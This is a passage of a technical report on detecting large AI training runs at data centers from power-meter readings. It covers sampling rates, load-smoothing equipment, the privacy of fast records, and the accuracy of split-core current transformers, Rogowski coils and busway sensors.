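With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and 288 five-minute windows in a day, each meter would raise about three false alarms a day, and forty feeder meters would raise about 115. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a test that accumulates evidence across windows and raises an alarm only when the total is strong. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that included no large training run. The test's guarantee assumes that the windows are independent, but at a real site something in the background might cause false alarms for weeks. An operator can also disguise training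 well enough to escape some of these checks, though in the tests this reduced either throughput or learning efficiency.

### Readings per second and averaging time

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower and slower meters. Detection still worked if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

To record a cycle at its true frequency, a meter needs more than two readings per cycle. The search band goes up to 1.7 Hz, so covering all of it takes more than 3.4 readings a second. At two readings a second, a 1.3 Hz cycle appears in the record as 0.7 Hz, but the tracker still finds it because it only needs a persistent cycle somewhere in the band. Some meters have a sharp filter that removes any cycle too fast for their reporting rate, and those meters need the higher rate. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, and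 at one every two seconds it was no better than chance.

Grid operators have run into the same effect. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a crypto-mining site in Texas whose power oscillated in October 2024. An instrument reporting 30 times a second showed a 25 MW swing at 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder at the same place showed that the swing was really 50 MW at about 23 Hz.

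It's wise to sample faster than the theoretical minimum. An engineer suggested after a webinar that the usable limit is a quarter of the reporting rate, and Chatterjee (2026), in *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, agreed that the frequencies of interest should be well below the theoretical limit. At a quarter, a 1.7 Hz cadence would need about seven readings a second, so ten a second looks like a sensible specification.

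The averaging time matters as much as the number of readings. If a meter averages power over a window of τ seconds, a cycle with frequency f keeps only this fraction of its size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When τ is one second and f is 1 Hz, every window contains exactly one complete cycle. Wherever the window starts, it includes the whole high phase and the whole low phase, so every reading is the same. The formula gives the same result because sin(π) is zero. The table shows how much of the cycle remains in the readings at three cadences.

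| Averaging time | Cadence 0.6 Hz | Cadence 1 Hz | Cadence 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.25 s | 96% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.5 s | 86% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 s | 50% | 0% | 21% |
| 2 s | 16% | 0% | 0% |

With half-second averages, the tracker still caught 94 percent of runs. Averaging over half a second shrinks a 1.5 Hz cycle by 70 percent, but it also weakens the background at nearby frequencies, and the tracker only compares the two. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent, even though the meter was still reporting twenty times a second. A planner therefore has to check both the reporting rate and the averaging window. A meter advertised as updating ten times a second may be reporting a sliding one-second average, and Chatterjee notes that manufacturers don't always publish details of their internal filters. An inspector could test for this by switching a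 load on and off once a second and checking whether the swings appear in the record.

Ordinary billing data is far too coarse to recognise training. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. The control systems utilities use to monitor the grid are faster but still too slow, typically updating every 1 to 5 seconds according to Chatterjee and colleagues.

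A class 0.2 meter may be wrong by at most 0.2 percent under the conditions its standard lays down, which is 5 kW on a 2.5 MW feeder. If it reports one average every 15 minutes, the verifier gets an excellent figure for the energy used but can't see the 750 kW swings. A clamp-on sensor that is wrong by 1 percent would show those swings as between 742 and 758 kW, and ten readings a second would be enough for the tracker. The class 0.2 meter may well calculate power much more often than it reports it, so the first thing to ask the manufacturer is whether the meter can output the faster values.

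A verifier at the grid connection may not need a new kind of instrument. Phasor measurement units, which utilities install to track voltage and current across a network, report 30 to 120 times a second and work well for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz. That range covers the whole band the tracker searches.

### Faster sensors on single chips

Two experiments used much faster sensors on one chip at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski probe around the supply cable of an H200 and took 10 million samples a second. They collected 930 five-second traces as the chip ran seventeen open language models and twenty-five other tasks, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models it had not seen. The most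 recognizable part of training was the update to the model's weights, a step that inference does not have. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip draws less power during it.

The probe could not measure the chip's power because it has no voltage input and responds only to changes faster than about 34 Hz, so it misses the steady current. The software used 30 quantities that don't depend on the size of the signal, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and the fraction of time the chip was quiet. None of these would change if the probe read 3 percent high.

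Kimpson's H200 monitor, which detected all 188 hidden training episodes, used 25 quantities of the same kind, so it didn't need a calibrated power reading either.

Gargiulo and Kulp's software learns to recognise training, so it has to work on chips and jobs it did not learn from. When Kimpson tried two of their trained classifiers on his own recordings, one labeled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. His own monitor avoids this problem by learning only the declared work, but an alarm then means that the work is undeclared, not necessarily that it is training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. The recordings of declared work also need to span several days. When he used a few minutes from a single run, the check flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

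Gargiulo and Kulp still got 95 percent accuracy after thinning their samples to 38,000 a second, so their sensors could have been slower. But that rate is thousands of times faster than that of a feeder meter that reports ten times a second. The detail they relied on would probably not reach the feeder either, because power supplies smooth it and thousands of other chips blur it. A verifier using this method has to put a sensor on or near each chip.

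### How far to trust the 96 percent

The cadence is well documented. Companies that train large models have published it, and utilities are writing rules to limit it. The detection rate is much less certain, because it comes entirely from simulation. Ko and Zhu could not find public measurements from the newest data centers, and Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference, which they deliberately made noisy. They plan to test the tracker on a real training run across many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.

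The single-chip experiments can't fill this gap, because a single chip never waits for others. On one A100, the iteration cadence changed the power by only about 0.4 percent. So far, experiments on real hardware have measured a different signal from the one a feeder meter would record.

The search band may also be too narrow. Choukse and colleagues say that power drops can come more than once a second or only once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. An honest run with a ten-second cycle (0.1 Hz) would fall below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The verifier could lower that limit by using longer frames. Slow cycles are easier to measure, since a one-second average keeps 98 percent of a 0.1 Hz cycle's amplitude, but they take longer to confirm.

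Other loads can look like training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves, and a power controller that switched back and forth. Classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other measures labeled at least 97 percent of these traces as training. The controller example is realistic, since power management on a real A100 produces a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varies. A site that repeatedly runs the same large batch of inference might also trigger an alarm. Any small training runs that the agreement allows will have a regular cycle too.

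The verifier could record each site's known power cycles during an initial inspection, as gravitational-wave researchers do for the electrical noise in their detectors. It could also compare meters with synchronized clocks. If power on forty feeders rises and falls together, a single large job is a more likely explanation than forty separate controllers. An alarm would still only give inspectors a reason to visit or ask questions.

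### Smoothing equipment and where the meter goes

Grid operators are starting to limit these swings, which can damage generators and make the voltage unstable. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed rules, including one from the Texas grid operator that would not let a site's load repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. A training run that draws 100 MW and drops by 30 percent every second would swing by 30 MW, so an honest data center operator would have to smooth out its load. A meter on the grid side of the smoothing equipment might then record an almost flat line.

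*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how storage in the racks, in the uninterruptible power supplies or for the whole facility can smooth the fluctuations upstream. Rack storage is the most awkward for a verifier. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that turns sudden changes into gradual ones lasting thirty seconds or more, with no change to the software. If it acted like a thirty-second average, a 1 Hz swing would shrink to at most about 1 percent of its original size. In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a 10 kW prototype for $3,500 in parts and ran a real training load on it. Both are research designs, but the rules give operators a reason to buy something like them.

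The sensor has to go between the storage and the chips. If the storage is a large battery near the substation, meters on the feeders are enough. If each row has its own storage, the meter should go on the busway. If the storage is inside the racks, eight racks that could have shared one busway meter need eight sensors, probably on the direct-current side. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the verifier could also meter the storage. It must charge and discharge in time with the training to keep the grid side flat, so its power shows the training cadence.

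Many uninterruptible power supplies can run in two modes. Krajacic and colleagues describe one in which the computers draw power through the unit's converters and another, called Eco mode, that bypasses them. Switching modes could change what an upstream meter records even when the computers' work stays the same, so it would be safer to put the sensor downstream of the unit, where the mode matters less.

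An agreement should also require operators to declare any smoothing built into the chips or their software, because moving the meter can't avoid its effects.

### What a fast record gives away

A fast meter also reveals more about the operator's business. A monthly energy total shows roughly how busy a site was. Ten readings a second would show when each large training run started, how often it crashed, and how long each step took, which a competitor could use to estimate how efficiently the company trains. Much faster measurements near the chip can reveal even more sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from chips' physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text. Operators will reasonably object if an inspector wants to store 10 million samples a second.

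The two sides would therefore have to negotiate the sampling rate. The verifier has little reason to ask for the maximum, since ten readings a second should be enough to detect the cadence. A low rate also makes the data easier to transmit and store. Ten readings a second come to 864,000 a day, which fits in a few megabytes, while one probe taking 10 million two-byte samples a second produces about 1.7 terabytes a day. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, notes that utilities struggle to transmit and store continuous waveform recordings.

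A limit on the sampling rate must apply to what the meter stores or sends out, because the meter still has to sample the waveform many times per cycle internally. A filter in the device could remove everything faster than a few hertz before the data reaches memory, and the operator could inspect that filter. Alternatively, the meter could run the tracker itself and give inspectors only the score, much as Chatterjee and colleagues suggest analyzing waveforms at the substation and sending only a summary to the control room. That would protect the operator best, but if someone later invented a better detector, the inspectors would have no old records to run it on.

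## Clamp-on sensors: split-core current transformers and Rogowski coils

Some clamp-on sensors can be off by 3 percent, while others are accurate enough for billing. Split-core current transformers (CTs) and Rogowski coils both suit a data center's alternating-current circuits. They sense the magnetic field around a conductor but have different sources of error.

### Why a split core adds error

The conductor passes once through a CT's core, which carries the conductor's magnetic field to a winding of many turns. The alternating field drives a current through the winding, and that current produces an opposing field that almost cancels the conductor's. The winding's current times its number of turns therefore nearly equals the current in the conductor, so a 4,000-to-5 CT has 800 turns.

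The cancellation can't be complete, because with no field left in the core, nothing would drive the current in the winding. A small part of the conductor's current keeps the core magnetized and never reaches the output. Engineers call this part the magnetizing current, and it causes most of a CT's error:

I_conductor = N × I_winding + I_magnetizing

N is the number of turns. The three currents don't peak at the same moment, so the sum has to allow for their timing. The magnetizing current peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the output current. Leaving it out makes the output run slightly ahead of the true current and also a little too small. Two figures describe the result:

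Ratio error = (marked ratio × output − true current) / true current × 100%

Phase displacement = phase angle of the output − phase angle of the true current

A closed ring of steel needs very little magnetizing current. If the ring is half a meter around and its steel carries a magnetic field 10,000 times more easily than air, it resists the field only as much as 0.05 mm of air would. The halves of a split core never meet perfectly. Two joints with gaps of 0.05 mm each, about the width of a fine hair, add 0.1 mm of air and triple the magnetizing current. *Phase compensation method and apparatus for current transformers*, a US patent, attributes the larger phase errors of split-core CTs to this effect, and notes that these errors matter much more for measuring power than for measuring current.

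The number of turns matters even more than the gap. For a core that is far from its magnetic limit, the phase displacement is roughly

arctan(R / 2πfL), where L = μ₀AN² / (g + l/μᵣ)

R is the resistance of the winding and everything connected to it, f is the supply frequency, and L is the winding's inductance. A is the core's cross-section, g the total gap, l the length of the steel path, μ₀ the magnetic constant, and μᵣ the factor of 10,000.

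With a core cross-section of 10 square centimeters, a resistance of 0.5 ohms and a 60 Hz supply, the output of an 800-turn CT with the two hair-width gaps would be 0.014° ahead of the true current. A 200-to-5 CT for a 180 A rack feed has 40 turns, and on the same core its output would be 5.7° ahead, compared with 1.9° without the gaps. Split-core CTs with a 5 A output therefore have their largest phase errors on small circuits.

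The gap also changes. In *An online self-correction method to improve accuracy of split-core current transformer*, Teng, Wang and colleagues (2022) attribute this to imperfect installation, vibration and temperature. In their most extreme test, a gap of 0.52 mm produced ratio errors of up to 30.9 percent and phase displacements of up to 648 milliradians, or 37°. They added a second winding that switches on and off, and software that calculates the error from the resulting change. This reduced the errors to below 0.2 percent and 0.3 milliradians. Their device is a prototype, but it suggests that a sensor with a gap can still be accurate if it can measure its own error.

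A verifier could also calibrate cheaper sensors in place against a more accurate one. NYISO, New York's grid operator, has described a system in which crews clamp a very accurate split-core sensor onto live conductors in substations of up to 765,000 V. The system compares the sensor's readings with those of an existing CT that is too inaccurate for billing, then programs the corrections into a revenue meter. The verifier's corrections would hold only as long as the gap in each cheaper sensor stayed the same.

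Gaps have the advantage of reducing the magnetism left in a core after a short circuit. A closed core may stay magnetized at 70 to 80 percent of its limit until someone demagnetizes it, according to the IEEE Power System Relaying Committee's *Practical Aspects of Rogowski Coil Applications to Relaying* (2010). A gap of 0.01 to 0.03 percent of the core's length reduces this leftover magnetism to an acceptable level.

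### Accuracy classes

Buyers compare CTs by accuracy class. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers* defines accuracy class as a label for a transformer whose errors stay within set limits under prescribed conditions. The most important condition is the conductor's current relative to the CT's rating.

American manufacturers mostly follow C57.13, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. Its classes limit a single figure, the transformer correction factor (TCF), which combines both kinds of error into the resulting error in measured power. Continental Control Systems' *CT Accuracy Standards*, a page from a manufacturer of split-core CTs, gives the formula:

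TCF = RCF − β / 2600

RCF is the true ratio divided by the marked ratio, and β is the phase displacement in minutes of arc, or sixtieths of a degree. *Instrument Transformer Errors* (2016), a presentation from PJM, another US grid operator, explains that the classes apply to loads with power factors between 0.6 and 1.0. The 2600 comes from the worst case in that range, a power factor of 0.6, where a phase displacement of one minute changes the measured power by about one part in 2600.

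A phase displacement of half a degree therefore changes the measured power by 1.15 percent at a power factor of 0.6, but by only 0.12 percent at 0.99. Computer equipment usually has a power factor close to 1, so phase displacement causes much less error on its feeders than the standard assumes. Ratio error causes the same percentage error in measured power at any power factor.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard, IEC 61869-2, limits ratio error and phase displacement separately. The table shows the IEEE limits on TCF and the IEC limits on ratio error, both of which widen at low load.

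| Class | At 100% of rated current | At 20% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1.2 | ±1.2% | ±2.4% | no limit | no limit |
| IEEE 0.6 | ±0.6% | ±1.2% | no limit | no limit |
| IEEE 0.3 | ±0.3% | ±0.6% | no limit | no limit |
| IEEE 0.15S | ±0.15% | ±0.15% | ±0.15% | no limit |
| IEC 1 | ±1.0% | ±1.5% | ±3.0% | no limit |
| IEC 0.5 | ±0.5% | ±0.75% | ±1.5% | no limit |
| IEC 0.2S | ±0.2% | ±0.2% | ±0.35% | ±0.75% |

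The IEEE figures come from SASO's *IEEE Standard Requirements for Instrument Transformers* (2018), a draft in which the Saudi standards body adopts the IEEE text. TESCO's *Instrument Transformer Testing Review* (2024), a training presentation, lists class 0.3 for revenue metering and classes 0.6 and 1.2 for indicating instruments. Classes with an S in the name stay accurate over a wider range of currents.

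The limits widen because steel is harder to magnetize when the field is weak. The magnetizing current therefore falls more slowly than the conductor's current and becomes a larger share of it. The error in watts still shrinks, which makes the wider limits less important. On a feeder that carries 2.5 MW at the CT's rated current, a class 0.3 CT may be wrong by 7.5 kW at full load. If the chips go idle and the load drops to 250 kW, the CT may be wrong by 0.6 percent, or 1.5 kW.

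An oversized CT is a worse problem. A 3,000 A sensor on a 180 A rack feed would always operate at 6 percent of its rating. Ordinary IEEE accuracy classes set no limits below 10 percent, so the class on the label would not guarantee the accuracy of the readings.

The class also depends on the burden, which is the electrical load on the CT's winding, including the meter's input and the wires leading to it. A label such as "0.3 B-0.2" means class 0.3 accuracy with a burden of up to 0.2 ohms. Common 12-gauge copper wire adds about 0.1 ohms over a ten-meter run and back, half of that allowance. A lower burden can also cause trouble. According to the text that SASO adopts, a CT that meets its class with the standard test burdens may not meet it with an electronic meter, whose burden is a nearly pure resistance.

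PJM says manufacturers test every metering CT at two or more operating points and record the results on a card or in a report. A verifier should ask for that record because it gives the errors of the actual device, not just the limits of its class. However, Continental Control Systems' *Application Note* (2017) points out that C57.13 was not coordinated with the US standards for complete meters, so a system with a C57.13 CT may still miss their limits.

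### What manufacturers promise

SEL, which supplies protection equipment to utilities, sells a flexible split-core CT with a 5 A output for conductors carrying 100 to 3,000 A. Its openings range from 3.5 to 8 inches, large enough for thick cables or several cables together. SEL lists an accuracy of ±3 percent for every size, though the larger ones may well be more accurate because they have more turns. A verifier who hasn't calibrated each sensor still has to allow for ±3 percent, or 75 kW on a 2.5 MW feeder, which would power about 30 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs with their share of cooling.

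The Accu-CT, a split-core CT from Continental Control Systems, is much more accurate. MicroDAQ's *Accu-CT Revenue Grade Split Core Current Transformer* lists a model at $77. Its ratio error is within ±0.75 percent and its phase displacement within ±0.5°, both from 1 to 120 percent of its rated current. A circuit needs three, so the sensors for one rack feed would cost $231. At a power factor of 0.99, the two errors together could change the power reading by at most about 0.9 percent.

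Buyers can pay for more accuracy. Continental Control Systems also offers the family in classes 0.6 and 0.3, and one larger model in IEC class 0.2S. eGauge's *High-Accuracy AC Split-Core CTs (AccuCT)* lists class 0.6 versions with an optional certificate, for use with eGauge meters in applications such as billing. A planner therefore can't judge a sensor's accuracy from the word "clamp-on". One split-core CT may be fifteen times as accurate as another, and the better one may meet the same class as a closed-core CT.

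But the accurate ones tend to be small. The $77 model has an opening of about three quarters of an inch and is rated for at most 250 A, so it suits a 180 A rack feed but not a 3,500 A feeder. eGauge also sells a revenue-grade sensor with an 80 mm opening. A very large feeder usually has several smaller cables in parallel for each phase, so the installer could put a sensor on each cable and add up the readings. With ten cables per phase, a feeder would need 30 sensors instead of three, though independent errors would partly cancel. If the feeder uses solid copper bars, the planner may have to choose between a large, less accurate split core and a Rogowski coil.

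### Current output, voltage output and the open-circuit hazard

A traditional CT delivers up to 5 A or 1 A to the meter. The smaller clamp-on sensors described above contain a resistor that turns the winding's current into a low voltage, usually 0.333 V at the rated current. Because the winding doesn't have to deliver amperes, it can have many more turns, which reduces the error on small circuits.

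Voltage output also removes a serious danger of 5 A CTs. In normal use, the winding's current cancels nearly all of the conductor's magnetic field. If someone disconnects the meter from a 5 A CT while the conductor is live, the winding's current stops, and the conductor's whole current magnetizes the core until it saturates, or can't hold any more magnetic field. Each time the conductor's current reverses, the core's field flips rapidly from one limit to the other and induces a short voltage spike in every turn of the winding. The spikes from hundreds of turns add up to a dangerous voltage.

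The voltage across a CT's open secondary winding can reach 10,000 V, according to the IEEE Power System Relaying Committee, which could kill someone or burn through the CT's insulation. IEEE C57.13 prohibits operating a CT with its secondary open, but requires that it survive one minute in that state in an emergency if the voltage peaks at no more than 3,500 V. For higher voltages, the standard advises the user to consider a voltage-limiting device.

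An installer therefore wires a 5 A CT through a shorting block, a terminal strip that can connect the two ends of the winding directly. A technician must close the short before unplugging the meter, so an inspector who wants to swap the verifier's meter during a routine inspection would need an electrician who knows the procedure. The $77 sensor needs no shorting block. *Electromagnetic Simulation of Split-Core Current Transformer for Medium Voltage Applications* (Paudel, Siddharth and colleagues, 2018) describes a class 1 clamp-on CT designed at ABB, an electrical equipment manufacturer, with a low-voltage output chosen partly to reduce the hazard of an open winding. Utilities had wanted a sensor that crews could fit without interrupting service.

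A low-voltage signal is easier to disturb. If a sensor gives 333 mV at its rated current, one millivolt of interference at the supply frequency can shift the reading by 0.3 percent of full scale. To limit interference, installers usually use twisted pairs or shielded cable and keep the leads short.

### How a Rogowski coil works

A Rogowski coil is a long, thin winding on a flexible core made of plastic or rubber instead of iron. *Design and applications of Rogowski coil sensors for power system measurements*, a review by Shafiq, Stewart and colleagues, derives the coil's output from two basic laws.

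A current i in a long straight conductor produces a magnetic field at distance r of

B = μ₀i / 2πr

If the coil has N small turns of area A, evenly spaced around a circle of radius r, the total field passing through them is

Φ = μ₀NAi / 2πr = M × i

M is the mutual inductance, which depends only on the coil's dimensions and number of turns. Faraday's law says that a changing field induces a voltage equal to its rate of change, with the opposite sign, so

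v = −M × di/dt

A Rogowski coil's output voltage is proportional to the current's rate of change. If the current is a sine wave, the voltage is also a sine wave, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Its size is 2πf × M × I, where f is the supply frequency, M is the coil's mutual inductance, and I is the current. A common coil gives 100 mV for 1,000 A at 50 Hz, which makes M about 0.32 microhenries. At 60 Hz, the same coil gives 120 mV for the same current, so a meter set for 50 Hz will read 20 percent high unless it corrects for the difference.

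To recover the current, a circuit or a program has to add up the voltage over time, which mathematicians call integration:

i(t) = −(1/M) ∫ v dt

Integration makes the reading independent of the supply frequency, but it also accumulates any small constant error in the electronics. With the coil above, an error of 10 microvolts would look like a current that grows by 31 A every second. Practical integrators are therefore slightly leaky, meaning that the effect of old values gradually fades. This stops the drift but also removes slow changes in the signal, which sets a lower limit on the frequencies the sensor can measure.

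According to Shafiq and colleagues, integrators with amplifiers work up to a few kilohertz, while simple circuits without amplifiers suit frequencies above 100 kHz. Analog electronics drift with temperature and need expensive periodic calibration. A meter that already samples the waveform can avoid some of these problems by integrating in software.

### No saturation and a wide frequency range

Air can't saturate, so the coil's output stays proportional to the current, however large the current is. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee shows an output that is linear from 1 A to 100,000 A. A verifier could use one model of coil on both a 180 A rack feed and a 3,500 A feeder, but the signal would be much weaker on the rack feed. At 60 Hz, the common coil described above gives about 420 mV at 3,500 A but only 22 mV at 180 A, where 1 mV of interference could cause a 5 percent error. The better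 split-core CTs therefore have the advantage on small circuits.

An open Rogowski coil is also safe to handle, because its output is only millivolts in normal use and roughly 10 V or less even during a short circuit. The coil is light and bends around awkwardly shaped bars.

Some Rogowski coils can respond to frequencies well above 1 MHz, which is why researchers use them to study single chips. Adding turns strengthens a coil's signal but narrows its frequency range. Shafiq and colleagues describe a laboratory coil with 30 turns that resonated at 61 MHz. Doubling the turns doubled its sensitivity but lowered the resonance to 36 MHz. A coil for 50 or 60 Hz needs far more turns, and one built for currents of up to 1,200 A had 1,470.

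### Position, neighboring conductors and temperature

In theory, the conductor's position inside the coil doesn't affect the reading. By Ampère's law, the field added up around any closed loop depends only on the current passing through the loop. An off-center conductor produces a stronger field on one side and a weaker one on the other, and the two balance out. A conductor outside the loop adds nothing to the total.

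This works only if the turns are perfectly even and the loop closes completely. A coil that opens has a joint with few or no turns, and a flexible coil may stretch or bend unevenly. The coil will under-read a conductor close to the joint, and the field of a neighboring conductor can leak in at that point and affect the reading. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee puts the accuracy of flexible split coils at 1 to 3 percent, with conductor position causing an error of about 2 percent. Rigid coils that don't open are typically accurate to 0.5 percent, and designers can reach 0.1 percent.

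A split Rogowski coil tolerates small misalignments at the joint better than a split iron core does. A slight mismatch barely changes the size of the coil's signal and doesn't change its phase, whereas in an iron core it affects both.

IEC 61869-10, the standard for these sensors, requires manufacturers to test a coil in four positions. In the reference position, the conductor is centered and at right angles to the coil. In the others, the coil is tilted, the conductor is pushed against one side, or a second conductor carrying the same current touches the outside of the coil. The last case resembles a switchboard, where the three phases run side by side.

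Mingotti, Peretto and Tinarelli (2019), in *Effects of Multiple Influence Quantities on Rogowski-Coil-Type Current Transformers*, ran these tests on commercial coils: one rigid coil that does not open and two split coils that their manufacturers rated at ±1 percent. At room temperature, position hardly affected the rigid coil. One split coil exceeded its limit when the conductor was against its side, and the other did when a conductor was outside it.

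Temperature made this worse. The team tested each coil at 5, 22 and 40 °C, and all three exceeded their limits in some positions away from the center. The rigid coil's error reached about seven times its 0.5 percent limit when the coil was tilted. Phase displacement stayed negligible throughout, at about a milliradian.

These errors don't include the error in the coils' marked ratios. The manufacturers supplied no calibration figures, so the team measured the ratios itself and used the results as the baseline. Based on those measurements, one split coil read about 5 percent lower than its label implied, and the other 1.6 percent lower. The 22,000-ohm resistor on each output may be part of the cause, since the standard specifies a load of 2 million ohms. Whatever the cause, a verifier should calibrate each coil together with the meter that will be connected to it.

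A later study, *Accuracy Type Test for Rogowski Coils Subjected to Distorted Signals, Temperature, Humidity* (Mingotti, Costa and colleagues, 2022), tested three 1 percent coils from −5 to 40 °C at three humidity levels, in each of the four positions. A neighboring conductor shifted the ratio error by up to 1 percent, which is the coils' entire error limit. Moving the measured conductor off center shifted the error by 0.3 percent in one coil and had little effect on the others. Heat made two of the coils read lower and the third read higher, so a verifier can't apply one temperature correction to every model.

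On a 2.5 MW feeder, a 1 percent shift is 25 kW. These errors won't cancel across a site if the installer fits every coil the same way next to the same kind of neighboring conductor. A plastic holder that keeps the conductor centered would prevent some of the error, and the installer can turn the joint away from the other phases. A better coil would also help. In a test at 60,000 A, the IEEE Power System Relaying Committee found that a conductor 5 cm from a coil made of two printed circuit boards had an influence below 0.01 percent.

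The Bologna researchers also criticize the standard for testing one factor at a time. A coil in a cabinet may be warm, off-center and next to another conductor all at once, and the combined error is hard to predict from separate tests.

Iron-core sensors have the same weaknesses, though there is less published data on the size of split-core errors. C57.13 notes that a CT's errors can depend on its location and orientation relative to nearby conductors carrying large currents.

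### Harmonics and the integrator

Server power supplies don't draw a perfect sine wave, so their current contains harmonics, which are components at multiples of the supply frequency. These are a minor problem for the coils. In *Effect of Proximity, Burden, and Position on the Power Quality Accuracy Performance*, Mingotti, Costa and colleagues (2022) tested three coils with currents whose harmonics amounted to 4.8 and 9.2 percent of the main component. Position affected the reading about a hundred times more than the harmonics did. Changing the load on the coil's output from 1 million to 1 billion ohms shifted the ratio error by no more than 0.035 percentage points.

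A Rogowski coil's integrator can introduce much larger errors than the coil itself. *Applicability of Combined Transducers for Distorted Current Metering in Electrical Substations* (2024) compares two commercial flexible coils with and without their manufacturers' integrators. Without the integrators, both coils measured harmonics up to 2,500 Hz with errors below 1 percent. With the integrators, one coil shifted the phase of the fifth harmonic by more than 50° and the tenth by more than 120°, while the other stayed within 8°.

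This would hardly matter for energy measurement. If the fifth harmonic made up 5 percent of the current and 2 percent of the voltage, it would carry only about 0.1 percent of the power. It would matter more to a verifier trying to recognize equipment by the shape of its current. The 2023 edition of the IEC's general standard for these sensors has optional classes for accuracy at higher frequencies. WB1, for example, covers frequencies up to 3 kHz. In a label such as 0.5-WB1, the 0.5 gives the accuracy at the supply frequency.

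### Steady current and slow changes

Neither sensor can measure a steady direct current. A CT needs a changing field to drive a current through its winding, and a Rogowski coil's output is zero when di/dt is zero. A large direct current can also make a CT misread the alternating current in the same conductor, because it magnetizes the core in one direction and pushes it toward saturation. Other clamp-on sensors can measure direct current. Yokogawa's *Understanding Split Core Current Transformer Design, Operation, & Applications* describes the fluxgate sensor, which drives a small core in and out of saturation and detects how an outside field changes the timing.

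This is why Gargiulo and Kulp's Rogowski probe, which has a lower frequency limit of about 34 Hz, could show rapid fluctuations in a GPU's direct-current supply but not the total energy the chip used.

The effect of a lower limit is easy to estimate. If the sensor behaves like the simplest kind of filter, with a lower limit of f_c, it keeps this fraction of a signal at frequency f:

f / √(f² + f_c²)

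A probe with a lower frequency limit of 34 Hz would shrink a power swing that repeats once a second to 3 percent of its true size. On a direct-current cable, it would mostly miss the swings that repeat with each iteration, as well as the energy.

On an alternating-current feeder, the cadence takes a different form, because training makes the size of the current's waves rise and fall. If I is the average size of the wave, m the relative size of the swing, f₀ the supply frequency and f the cadence, the current is

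i(t) = I × [1 + m cos(2πft)] × cos(2πf₀t)

Multiplying this out gives one wave at f₀ and two smaller ones at f₀ − f and f₀ + f. For a cadence of 1 Hz on a 60 Hz supply, the three waves are at 59, 60 and 61 Hz. Everything the verifier needs is therefore close to 60 Hz, where both CTs and Rogowski coils work well. If the current on a 3,500 A feeder drops to 2,450 A in each exchange, the sensor's output also drops by 30 percent, and the meter can follow this from one cycle to the next. If the meter is also connected to the voltage, it can use the same current readings to calculate energy.

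The lower limit still matters on a feeder. By the same simple model, a coil with a lower limit of 34 Hz would read a 60 Hz current 13 percent low and shift it by about 30°, making the reading useless for energy measurement unless the meter corrects for these errors. With a limit of 0.5 Hz, the current reading would be almost exact, and the phase shift of about half a degree would change the measured power by 0.12 percent at a power factor of 0.99. A planner who wants energy readings from a Rogowski coil should ask for the integrator's lower limit and its phase error at the supply frequency.

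The table compares the sensors that a planner would most likely consider for alternating-current circuits.

| | Split-core CT, 5 A output | Split-core CT, 0.333 V output | Flexible Rogowski coil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ±3% for SEL's model | ±0.75% as standard; some models meet class 0.3 or 0.2S | 1–3%, plus about 2% for position |
| Frequency range | Manufacturers specify 50 or 60 Hz; the cadence shows as a change in amplitude | The same | Above 1 MHz for some coils; often 1.5–2 kHz with the integrator |
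| Size | Heavy steel core; openings of 3.5 to 8 inches, up to 3,000 A | Openings from under an inch to 80 mm; the smallest is for up to 250 A | Light and flexible; fits thick cables and copper bars at almost any current |
| Cost | Each circuit also needs a shorting block | $77 for the 250 A model | Depends largely on the integrator, unless the meter has one |
| What spoils the reading | A poorly closed joint, low current, long leads, direct current | A poorly closed joint, low current, interference, direct current | An off-center conductor, neighboring phases, temperature, a poor integrator |

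## Sensors built into busways, and metering direct-current power

Some data centers already have a meter on every row. Manufacturers sell busways with built-in sensors, so the verifier would not have to install any, but the operator owns these sensors and controls their data.

### How a busway feeds a row

A busway usually hangs above the racks. Cables from the switchboard enter a box at one end, called the end feed, where electricians bolt them to the busway's bars. Each plug-in box along the busway holds a circuit breaker, and a flexible cable called a whip runs from the box to a rack. A large rack draws power through several whips, so a verifier has to add up their readings.

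The housing encloses the bars, so the easiest places for a sensor are the end-feed and plug-in boxes, where the conductors come out as cables. The *CPM Product Brochure* (2023) from Starline, a busway maker owned by Legrand, describes one meter for the end feed and a smaller one for the plug-in boxes. According to Legrand's *Plug metering*, the smaller meter accepts six current inputs, enough for two three-phase outlets. ABB puts three current sensors in a plug-in box and connects many boxes to one control unit, which can read up to 96 sensors.

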